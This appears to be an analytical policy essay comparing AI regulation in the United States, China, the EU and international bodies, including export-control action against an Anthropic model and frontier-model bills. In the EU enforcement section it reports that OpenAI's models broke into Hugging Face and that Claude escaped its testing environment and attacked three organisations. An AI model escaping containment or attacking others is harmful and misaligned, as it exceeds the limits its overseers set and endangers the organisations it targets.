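This is a clear case of conversion. Congress wrote the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals, not to take products away from American customers. American export rules have long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which helps explain how the directive could reach Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality, so the ban on foreigners in effect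 applied to everyone. Transformer's writer thinks officials intended that result from the start.

Export law leaves officials plenty of room to reinterpret it. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from public comment and the usual court review. These exemptions made the power quick to use, but lawyers object to them. Bullock calls the legal basis potentially questionable, since nobody designed these powers for AI models, and points out that Anthropic got no due process. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would also quickly stop any attempt to make the June order's review mandatory, because a president cannot create a compulsory permit system for an industry without a statute, and the order doesn't invoke one.

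Some also suspect that the June directive stemmed from an earlier dispute. In February the Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on the military use of its models, and a federal judge found that declaration unconstitutional. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute had anything to do with the directive, but without a published standard, outsiders can't check whether that is true.

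The government says it has not created a licence. The June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The review is voluntary, and the directive of 12 June was a national security measure under a different law. An official told Axios that Anthropic's model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. Each of these claims may be true. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to one president holding the power alone and using it in secret.

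### The bills in Congress

A statute could replace this improvised power with a public one. Members of Congress produced four main proposals between June and November 2026.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Testing | Power to block | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Frontier developers, with the main duties on those above $500 million in yearly revenue | Private auditors licensed by CAISI | None | Overrides laws "specifically regulating the development" of models for three years | Discussion draft |
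| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July | Developers that train a model above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Yearly audits of large developers; licensed organisations also assess the largest | Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Introduced 23 July |
| Senate draft, September | Developers of the most advanced models | Senators disagree about who should run the tests | The government could block a release, and the company could go to court | Overrides state AI laws | In negotiation, with no text published by mid-September |
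| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Frontier developers | Outside checks on the developer's work | Emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger | Sets a minimum, and states may go further | Outline released 19 November |

The June draft gave the government no power to block models, although a developer could pay up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety rules. Within weeks, a new proposal included that power. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require new findings. The developer would get a hearing at which the government would have to prove its case. The bill would also make this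 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, Anthropic would have had a hearing and a time limit on its restrictions.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by money as well as computing power. It classifies a developer as large if, over 36 months, the developer has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The lowest tier has no revenue test, so a well-funded laboratory with almost no revenue would still owe the basic duties.

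Licensed organisations would judge whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the size and likelihood of each. An auditor would have to weigh the value of a better coding assistant against a small chance of a biological attack, and no accepted method exists for doing so.

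The drafting shows that step-by-step law can correct earlier choices but can also lock them in. Sponsors shortened the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days, as in California, to 72 hours, as in New York. Officials would have to review their rules for safety frameworks every year and the coverage thresholds every two years. But they could only raise the compute threshold. Lowering it would take another Act of Congress, even though developers now get frontier performance from less computing power.

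The Senate negotiators, Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, want a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that they had not decided how much power the government should have. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, added her own framework of six principles. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says these principles should guide both legislation and executive action.

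Preemption is still the hardest clause to agree on, partly because nobody can be sure how far it would reach. The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" development, a phrase courts have not interpreted. Bullock expects judges to consider what a law does, not only what it mentions. The precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs as a regulation of slaughterhouses, a power federal law reserved for the federal government. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, any state could regulate slaughterhouses by framing its rules as sales bans. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might be preempted if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models.

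Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet but would not have passed it as written. It would have overridden the laws that states were likely to pass between 2027 and 2029, when the risks will probably be greater and easier to see, and might have locked in an inadequate 2026 standard indefinitely. The FRONTIER Act meets part of this objection by overriding state rules on only three subjects. The November outline meets all of it, but it gives up the single national standard that industry wants most.

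### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Associated Press figures in Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). Unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

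Rijo (2026) writes in *Democrats win Congress* that the election result upended Republican plans for preemption. Democratic committee chairs will be able to call hearings and demand documents, which could make the secret August framework public. Omer Tene, a lawyer quoted by Bracy, expects Congress to draw on the laws of California, Colorado, Illinois and New York. But Democrats are also divided. Some on the party's left want to curb superintelligence and halt new data centres, while Scott Peters, a moderate who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, complains that the debate is populist and short of facts.

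Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicts that a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, will pass in the first few months of 2027. By Hashim's count the morning after the midterms, Democrats might have 56 senators and as many as 261 House members, so they would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, notes that the president can veto the bill. If everyone votes, an override would take 67 senators and 290 House members, including at least 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans. A strong federal law therefore probably requires Trump's signature. Hashim thinks he might sign because the companies are softening their opposition and he dislikes losing, but this is a guess about how one person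 will react.

### China builds from the centre

China also regulated AI one problem at a time, but the central government made the rules and far fewer people could block them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, led the work on each set of rules.

The first rules, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022. They cover systems that select items for news feeds, suggest products on shopping sites and assign delivery drivers. Users must be able to turn off personalized recommendations, and firms may not use the algorithms to charge some customers unfairly high prices. Services able to shape public opinion must file details of their algorithms and their own risk assessments within ten working days of launch.

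Rules on synthetic media, or "deep synthesis", followed in January 2023. They require labels on artificial faces, voices and scenes that might mislead people, and extend the filing duty to companies that provide the tools. Officials had adopted the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and were already working on generative AI a few months later.

China's internet regulator published a draft rule on generative AI in April 2023. It would have made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, which no developer of a large language model could guarantee. After companies and scholars objected, the final version, in force from August, required companies only to take effective measures to improve the data. It also exempted research and any system that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. Supporters of the step-by-step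 method can point to this correction, made within four months, as a strong example of its benefits.

China kept its filing system from one set of rules to the next and strengthened it. For generative AI, a provider whose service could influence public opinion has to complete a security assessment and, in practice, wait for the regulator to accept its filing before a public launch. Under a technical standard from February 2024, for example, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. By the regulator's count, 64 generative services had completed the process by the end of 2023 and 302 a year later. China's filing requirement is therefore also close to a licence, although developers know what the test involves.

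Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in 2023 that the registry served as scaffolding, because each set of rules gave officials tools and know-how that made the next set easier to write. This is a nearly textbook case of increasing returns, and it meets the test of having an identifiable mechanism. Even if the original worry about news feeds disappeared, the existing officials, forms and company compliance teams would make filing the natural starting point for new rules.

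China has been slower to pass a single national AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Meanwhile, regulators added detailed labelling rules, and legislators put a short passage on AI into the Cybersecurity Law. On 3 November 2026 the national economic planning agency said, according to ifeng, that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. That legislation could be one broad law or several more narrow ones. The life-cycle standards may matter more, because the generative AI rules mostly apply only once a company offers something to the public.

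### What earlier choices made cheap and what they made hard

In the United States, federalism made it easy to start. One state could act without a national majority, and the next could copy its text. The state laws then changed the terms on which the federal government could preempt them. In 2025 Republicans offered nothing in exchange for preemption, but every bill in the table offers federal duties, and the June draft adopted some of California's. Because state duties were already in place, a member of Congress who voted to remove them without a replacement would visibly have made the public less safe. Trahan said Mythos's hacking ability moved her to back the June draft, so the state laws probably did more to shape the bargain than to create demand for one.

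Export law let the federal government easily stop a model in a single evening. It did not help officials decide which models to stop, explain their reasons or hear an appeal, and it gave the largest developers a private channel to the people who decide. Just Security's analysis suggests that these firms may prefer this arrangement to a statute, since they help to write the framework and can hope to influence who counts as a trusted partner. If so, they now have a reason to defend this use of export law, and a public licensing law will be harder to pass than it would have been in May.

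China's choices made it easy to add duties for any service that reaches the public, because a regulator can insert a new label or test into a process that companies already follow. But that process grew out of controlling what people read, and many of its tests check a model's output, especially on politics. They show little about whether a model could break into a hospital's computers. The rules also exempt unreleased systems, so they don't cover the stage at which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. To cover that stage, officials would need new expertise and access to laboratories, which the filing system doesn't give them.

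California's law covers even models that only the developer's staff use, because it requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send the state summaries of their findings. No state official tests whether those summaries are accurate. In China, a chatbot must pass an examination before the public can use it, but its developer can use a far more dangerous model internally without filing anything under the generative AI rules.

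## The case for one comprehensive law that other countries follow

American states and Chinese regulators have mostly dealt with AI one problem at a time and for their own residents. In 2024 the European Union passed the AI Act, a single broad law that its supporters expected to matter far beyond Europe. The Council of the EU, where national ministers vote on laws, announced that the Act "can set a global standard" (quoted in Crum, 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*).

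Supporters argue that one comprehensive law that other countries follow would make a treaty on commercial AI unnecessary. A treaty restrains a developer only if its own government agrees, but a law about what companies may sell needs no foreign government's agreement. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and a developer in California or Hangzhou that wants to sell to them has to meet European conditions. If it then sells the same product everywhere, people in other countries also benefit from European rules. Governments that want their own law can copy the finished text. The first large market to legislate should have the most influence, because companies will have organised their compliance around its law by the time a second one appears.

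Even if all of this is right, the AI Act leaves gaps that a treaty might fill. It doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or to a laboratory that offers nothing in Europe.

### How a European rule spreads

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect", describes two versions of it. In the de facto version, companies choose to apply a European rule worldwide. This requires a market too valuable to abandon and regulators who are able and willing to enforce strict rules. Companies must also be unable to escape the rule by moving the regulated activity elsewhere, and making a separate version of their product for Europe must cost more than it saves.

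Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer earns 100 a year in Europe, where following EU rules costs it 20. Following them everywhere else would cost another 30, and maintaining a separate European version would cost 50. One worldwide version then costs 20 + 30 = 50, two versions cost 20 + 50 = 70, and leaving Europe means giving up 100, so the developer applies the EU's rules everywhere. But if maintaining a separate version costs only 10, two versions cost 30, so the developer makes two and customers outside Europe gain nothing from the law. If European sales also bring in only 25, the developer leaves Europe. Stricter rules raise both the 20 and the 30, so past some point the developer does better by making a separate version or leaving Europe.

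Crum doubts that AI companies would find it hard to separate their markets. Internet platforms are difficult to divide because users everywhere share one network, but customers can easily swap one AI model for another, and software makers already tailor products to particular countries. This argument is convincing for applications such as hiring tools, but less so for the models underneath. A developer trains a frontier model once, so it can't test the model for dangerous abilities or document its training data for Europe alone. When the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company said it had to switch them off for everyone. Still, a developer can offer a finished model in some places and not others. In 2024 Meta withheld new image-capable Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

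In the de jure version, other governments copy the European text. To do so, they need a reason and institutions that can apply it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gave them a strong reason, because personal data can flow freely from the EU to countries whose protection the European Commission considers adequate. Crum notes that the GDPR inspired California's 2018 privacy act and Brazil's data protection law, while Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide. The AI Act offers no comparable reward to governments that copy it.

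### A law modelled on product safety

The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it power by treaty. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) explains that the EU can regulate many subjects through its power over the "internal market", the common market of the member states. In 2008 the EU used that power to create a standard method for regulating goods, the New Legislative Framework. Legislators set broad safety requirements, and private standards bodies supply the technical detail. Manufacturers then show that their goods comply, and national inspectors police what is on sale.

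The AI Act applies this method to software almost literally. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that, under Article 74 of the Act, the word "product" in the EU's existing regulation on market inspection now includes AI systems. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as unfairly scoring people in ways that threaten their rights. It requires chatbots and deepfakes to be recognisable as AI. Most of its detail concerns "high-risk" systems, and Crum finds that 44 of its 113 articles cover them.

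Software that ranks job applicants, for example, falls under employment, which is on the Act's list of high-risk areas. The company that makes the software, its "provider", must therefore keep a system for finding and reducing risks and state the software's intended purpose. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) traces the concept of intended purpose to the New Legislative Framework. If the provider follows a harmonised standard, written by the European bodies CEN and CENELEC at the Commission's request, the law presumes that the software meets the requirements the standard covers. The software must then go through a conformity assessment, in which most providers check their own work and declare that it complies. Once the software is on sale, a national market surveillance authority can investigate it and demand changes or ban it.

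This gave the EU trained inspectors and standards writers, so it did not have to found new bodies for each task. It also left much of the law's substance to those standards writers. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and softer technical standards within, and worry about the legitimacy of private bodies making decisions about people's rights.

Product safety regulation is also an awkward way to protect rights. Engineers can estimate how often a lift's brakes will fail, but there is no agreed way to decide how much risk of discrimination is acceptable. Kaminski and Selbst add that the Act gives individuals no right of redress, whereas under the GDPR a person can complain to a data protection authority and take that authority to court.

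Almada and Petit's *The EU AI Act* lists institutional path dependence among the reasons this combination of product safety and fundamental rights causes trouble. The claim holds up well. The Commission had alternatives in 2021, including a voluntary label and separate rules for each sector, and it had already written a law around individual rights in the GDPR. Its limited treaty powers made the product-safety form likely but not inevitable. That form stays in place because European standards bodies, testing firms and inspectors already know how to work this way and would have to learn any other.

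### The rules for general-purpose models

The draft Act assumed that each system has a single use, and ChatGPT invalidated that assumption. In a clear case of layering, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models and kept the rest of the structure.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | The area of use, such as hiring or policing | Being general-purpose, with heavier duties above 10^25 operations |
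| Main duties | Manage risks and show conformity before sale | Document the model; for the largest, also test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| Who supplies the detail | CEN and CENELEC | Companies, experts and others, through a code of practice |
| Who enforces | Mostly national authorities | The Commission's AI Office |

The law's two halves are hard to apply together when a small firm builds a hiring tool on a large developer's model. As the tool's provider, the firm is responsible for its faults, but it cannot inspect the model's training or correct a bias that began there. Legislators partly addressed this by requiring the model's developer to give technical information to firms that build on it.

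Legislators also had to decide which authority supervises which AI systems. The AI Office oversees a system if the company that made it also made the underlying model, while national authorities oversee most others. In 2026 legislators added exceptions for police, border control, courts and financial institutions.

A third difficulty is that product law applies mainly to goods on the market, but a frontier model can do damage before anyone sells it.

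### Why Europe and America diverged

In *A question of style?*, Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026) explain the difference between the EU and the United States through "policy style" and "regulatory style", meaning a government's usual way of making policy and rules. The EU tries to anticipate risks and writes a complete set of rules for them. The United States legislates one sector at a time or once a specific risk has become clear, and leaves much of the binding law to the states.

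Explaining AI laws by regulatory style can be circular if those laws are the only evidence of the style. Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein's *A Question of (Regulatory) Style?*, an earlier account of the project, lists other possible explanations: rivalry between digital powers, pressure groups, attitudes to risk and the structure of each federation. Federal structure probably explains much of the difference. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano's *Empires of Exceptionalism* argues that waiting might have split the EU's single market into competing national regimes, while California faced no immediate harm from inaction. The EU therefore wrote a single law before most members had AI laws to defend. Congress is trying to write one after the states have acted, which is why preemption causes much more trouble in Washington than in Brussels.

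More surprisingly, Harcourt and colleagues find the American approach stricter in practice, because governments can enforce it more easily. They also think it leaves more room to learn from experience. Crum, by contrast, sees the AI Act itself as a learning exercise, because so many of its standards remain open and its two halves are competing experiments in how to regulate.

### Delay for some duties, enforcement for others

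The high-risk rules, the Act's core, are not yet in force. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a 16-month delay, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, a one-year delay.

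Diplo's *The gap between AI rules and AI reality* blames the institutions that were supposed to make the Act work. The late standards left companies with no agreed way to show compliance, and many member states were slow to choose the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission then missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. A comprehensive law depends on all three at once, whereas California could bring SB 53 into force without waiting for a standards body.

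The European Parliament passed the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The process took about eight months from the Commission's proposal, which is quick for the EU. Legislators also used it to add a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, following a scandal over Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. This gives Crum's view some support. But the main change postponed rules that no company had yet had to follow, so legislators had no experience of applying them to learn from. Harcourt and colleagues have the better case so far on the high-risk rules.

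The claim about American enforceability needs a qualification. Colorado's short-lived 2024 law was the American law most like the EU's high-risk rules, with similar duties for developers and deployers. The American laws that took effect on time were narrower.

The amendment also shows how strongly older product law still influences the Act. Legislators moved the AI rules for machinery out of the Act and into the EU's Machinery Regulation, where the Commission will write the safety requirements. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, this change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. Machine makers will deal with the regulation they already know, but the Act is now slightly less comprehensive.

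The late-added chapter on general-purpose models is now further along than the original core. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, examine models and order developers to reduce risks. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)). The percentage is higher for developers with turnover above €500 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's sale, and that its powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

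These powers are close to what supporters hoped for, provided the AI Office has enough staff to use them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

OpenAI and Anthropic may provide the first real test. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the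 replies.

The legal difficulty comes from how the Act is written. It exempts research, and the models escaped during tests, before the companies had put them on sale. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. That reading seems reasonable, since the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes loss of control among the dangers covered by the duties on the largest models. If that reading is rejected, the EU will have strong powers over what American developers sell but much weaker ones over what happens in their laboratories.

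### Whether other countries are following

Crum wrote in 2025, too early to measure the Act's influence, so he asked whether the conditions for a Brussels effect were present. He concluded that "experimentalist governance" was more likely. In that theory, which Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed, several governments face the same uncertain problem, try different solutions and copy selectively from one another, with no central rule-setter. The EU would influence other governments and learn from them. Crum expected the bans to spread more easily than the rest of the Act because they are among its few precise rules.

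In 2026 Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, looked at what governments were doing and judged that the effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Many governments that might have copied the EU had moved away from hard regulation, towards other regional bodies or into closer arrangements with the United States or China. Chatham House attributes this partly to Europe having few frontier developers, and so less at stake in the industry it regulates. That matters more for a government choosing a partner than for a company, which has to follow the rules of any market it sells in. Most major developers agreed to the EU's code of practice, but that alone doesn't show that they changed anything outside Europe.

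*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, a July 2026 commentary from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, seems to contradict Chatham House. It compares the AI Act with the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and with the draft Great American AI Act, and finds that American law is moving towards a design much like the EU's. Both the federal draft and the AI Act define a product and who is responsible for it, require a safety check before sale and make companies report serious incidents. The federal draft is stricter on one point, because it requires an independent assessor where the EU usually accepts the provider's own declaration.

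But similar laws need not have a common source. The commentary places the American draft in the tradition of the US Consumer Product Safety Act, which Congress passed in 1972, long before the EU regulated AI. It also predicts that developers will follow the strictest American state's rules wherever their customers are, which would be a Brussels effect originating in California. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano claim direct European influence on California's vetoed SB 1047, but that bill covered only catastrophic harm from the largest models, while the AI Act covers nearly every use of AI, so any borrowing was loose. The three assessments are compatible if American legislators arrived at similar rules largely independently.

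South Korea, Brazil and Japan are better tests of whether other countries follow the EU, because each has considered a national AI law since the EU began drafting its own. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It sets duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring, a category much like the EU's, and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But it bans no uses of AI, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. Its threshold for the most powerful models is 10^26 operations, the American figure, rather than the EU's 10^25. South Korea also began applying its duties nearly two years before the EU will apply its own high-risk rules.

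Brazil's Bill 2338 is closer to the EU's AI Act. It would ban uses with "excessive" risk, set duties for high-risk systems and give people rights to an explanation and to human review. Those rights go further than the EU's law in protecting individuals. The Senate approved the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The vote is good evidence that the EU's design appealed to Brazilian senators, but the bill doesn't bind companies unless it becomes law.

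Japan took a different approach with its 2025 AI law, which promotes research and use, relies on companies to cooperate with the government and sets no fines. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) groups Japan with Britain, Canada and Singapore as "middle powers" that generally prefer soft law and international harmonisation. It advises the EU to develop a common approach with them.

On this evidence, the EU has spread its vocabulary of risk classes more successfully than its duties or penalties. This fits Kaminski and Selbst's view that the Act is "not well-designed to be exported". A government that copied the high-risk chapter would also need standards bodies, assessors and market inspectors ready to apply it, and several EU members did not have their own authorities ready on time. The chapter on general-purpose models should be easier to copy, because one specialised office can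 enforce most of it. A smaller country would still lack the EU's bargaining power if a developer decided that leaving its market would cost less than answering the regulator's questions.

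## The case for a network of linked institutions

A small country that can't make a frontier developer answer its questions could still use another government's test results, a shared technical standard or a UN scientific report. Supporters of the network route want to connect the bodies that produce these. They argue that the leading AI states will not give one organisation the powers it would need to govern AI. Many weaker bodies already exist, however, and governments can link them without a new treaty. If one stalls, the others can keep working.

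Many people already expected AI governance to consist of overlapping institutions when Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote about the subject. CFR's *Fragmentation in AI governance is the new normal* describes 2025 as the year when debate moved from an ideal of coherence to the reality of fragmentation. Separate institutions become a network only when each uses what the others produce.

### Strengthening the bodies that exist

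In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) call the present arrangement a weak regime complex. Some of its institutions draw on one another, as when the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI used work from the OECD, but most act alone. The results have been limited. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Fewer than a quarter then worked with the agency on the tools for applying it, and the rest faced no consequences.

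Roberts and colleagues attribute the difficulty of international cooperation on AI to both states and institutions. The "first-order" problems are that states have no common government to enforce their promises, and that they trust one another less because they see AI as a source of military and economic advantage. The "second-order" problems lie in the institutions that would normally help states cooperate. Bodies founded after the Second World War now have many more members and deal with harder subjects than their founders planned for, and newer bodies overlap with them.

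A new central organisation would face both kinds of problem. The IAEA, the usual model for such a body, opened in 1957 but gained substantial powers only after governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Wide agreement that nuclear weapons threatened human existence helped, and Roberts and colleagues see no such agreement about AI. They also argue that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology. This is their weakest point, since a few firms make nearly all the advanced chips.

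Roberts and colleagues would have existing bodies align their targets, share information, form partnerships and agree on how to settle conflicts, with new bodies mainly filling gaps. Their precedent is climate policy. After governments failed to reach a meaningful deal at Copenhagen in 2009, they relied less on one central bargain and encouraged local governments and companies to act as well. Reports from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, gave everyone a common reference. Roberts and colleagues therefore made expert advice the first priority for AI too. They doubted that the UN could supply it and proposed the OECD as a stopgap, perhaps with a mandate from the G20, which includes China. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, so they were too pessimistic about what it could do.

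### When redundancy helps

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, want a "network of networks" like the internet, where data can take another route if one link fails. Having several bodies work on the same problem would also provide natural experiments, so that governments could keep what worked. The internet has no central governing body. Volunteers, companies and other interested groups maintain its protocols, with limited government involvement. Kerry and colleagues concede that AI raises much wider questions of public policy, and that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet later.

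The comparison works well where several bodies do the same job. Suppose three institutes test a model for the same danger, and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027,

or under 3 per cent. But most AI bodies do different jobs. A scientific panel may identify a danger, an institute design a test for it, a standards body write the test down and a regulator require it. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is only 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. A network is sturdier than a single body when its members can replace one another and more fragile when each has to wait for the one before. These numbers are invented, but they show why adding bodies doesn't always add resilience.

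Several institutions may also fail at once. The United States belongs to the OECD, the G7 and the network of AI safety institutes, so a change in US policy could weaken all three.

Kerry and colleagues also cite Metcalfe's law, by which the value of a network grows with the square of the number of its connection points. The work of maintaining the network can grow almost as fast. Ten bodies form 45 pairs, and somebody has to keep each relationship going. If all ten dealt with one coordinator, they would need only ten links. That coordinator would be a modest central body with no power to command the others.

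### What a central body would do better

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares the two designs using older regimes for trade, the environment and security. It treats centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is mostly centralised under the World Trade Organization, while environmental policy is spread over hundreds of agreements.

A central body usually has more authority than a network of separate ones. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching WTO rules. The environmental treaties, by contrast, have sometimes undermined one another. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to adopt hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly thirty years to amend it to limit their use.

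Centralisation also saves money. A poor country or a charity can send someone to one organisation more easily than to ten, and ten organisations would compete for the same scarce machine-learning experts.

The main drawbacks of a central body are that it takes a long time to negotiate and is hard to adapt. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 per cent. Cihon and colleagues expect AI negotiations to be particularly slow, because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments. A large organisation may also cope badly with problems outside its original mission. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its own rule-making in the 1990s. A central body also gives lobbyists a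 single target, although a network favours powerful companies too, because they can afford to attend every meeting.

Strict rules and wide membership are hard to combine in one organisation. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change included few legal obligations so that the American president could join without a Senate vote. A network can offer separate agreements and let a reluctant power join the ones it likes.

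A network of institutions also allows forum shopping, in which governments or companies take an issue to whichever body suits them. Rich countries moved the dispute over intellectual property in trade from a UN trade body to another UN agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines left a slow arms-control forum and won a ban through a separate treaty. Cihon and colleagues leave open whether forum shopping would help or harm AI governance. In most of the successful cases they describe, the outcome reflected American power, which gives smaller states a reason to be wary of forum shopping.

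### Which mistake is harder to undo

A strong central body might still be the best outcome, but Cihon and colleagues warn against creating a poor one early. It could survive without achieving much and block better efforts, which they call "a fate worse than fragmentation". A public failure could also discredit the next proposal. They suggest periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, which end a rule unless governments renew it.

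Early fragmentation is hard to reverse too. Separate trade agreements eventually combined into the WTO, but only after decades of forum shopping and inaction. Early methods can also spread from one regime to another. Targets and timetables passed from a convention on air pollution to the Montreal Protocol, then to the Kyoto climate treaty and finally to countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement.

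AI may already have an example of one of Mahoney's reactive sequences. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI. The United States blocked it in the G7, negotiations moved to the OECD, and in 2020 fifteen countries launched the Global Partnership on AI, without China. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes China's new organisation as a counterpart to that partnership for developing countries. The sequence is weak evidence of path dependence, however, because China might have declined to join the original panel and had its own reasons to found an organisation. The UN also created its own scientific panel years later, so the US refusal delayed such a panel but did not prevent it.

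### The parts of the present network

| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Report each year on the evidence | Makes no policy recommendations |
| UN Global Dialogue | Bring all 193 member states together with companies and civil society | Cannot bind anyone |
| OECD | Write definitions and principles, classify incidents, compare countries | Mostly wealthy members, and gives only advice |
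| G7 Hiroshima process | Give developers a common form for reporting their safety practices | Voluntary |
| Safety institutes' network | Compare methods of testing models | Depends on developers for access |
| AI summits | Get leaders' attention and public promises | Priorities change with the host |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Harmonise technical standards and widen access to AI | Not yet fully operating |

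The UN panel has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year mandate. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's first report, according to which the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, left policy advice out of the report because they thought it would politicise the evidence.

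The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after consultations that drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Most other groups put safety first.

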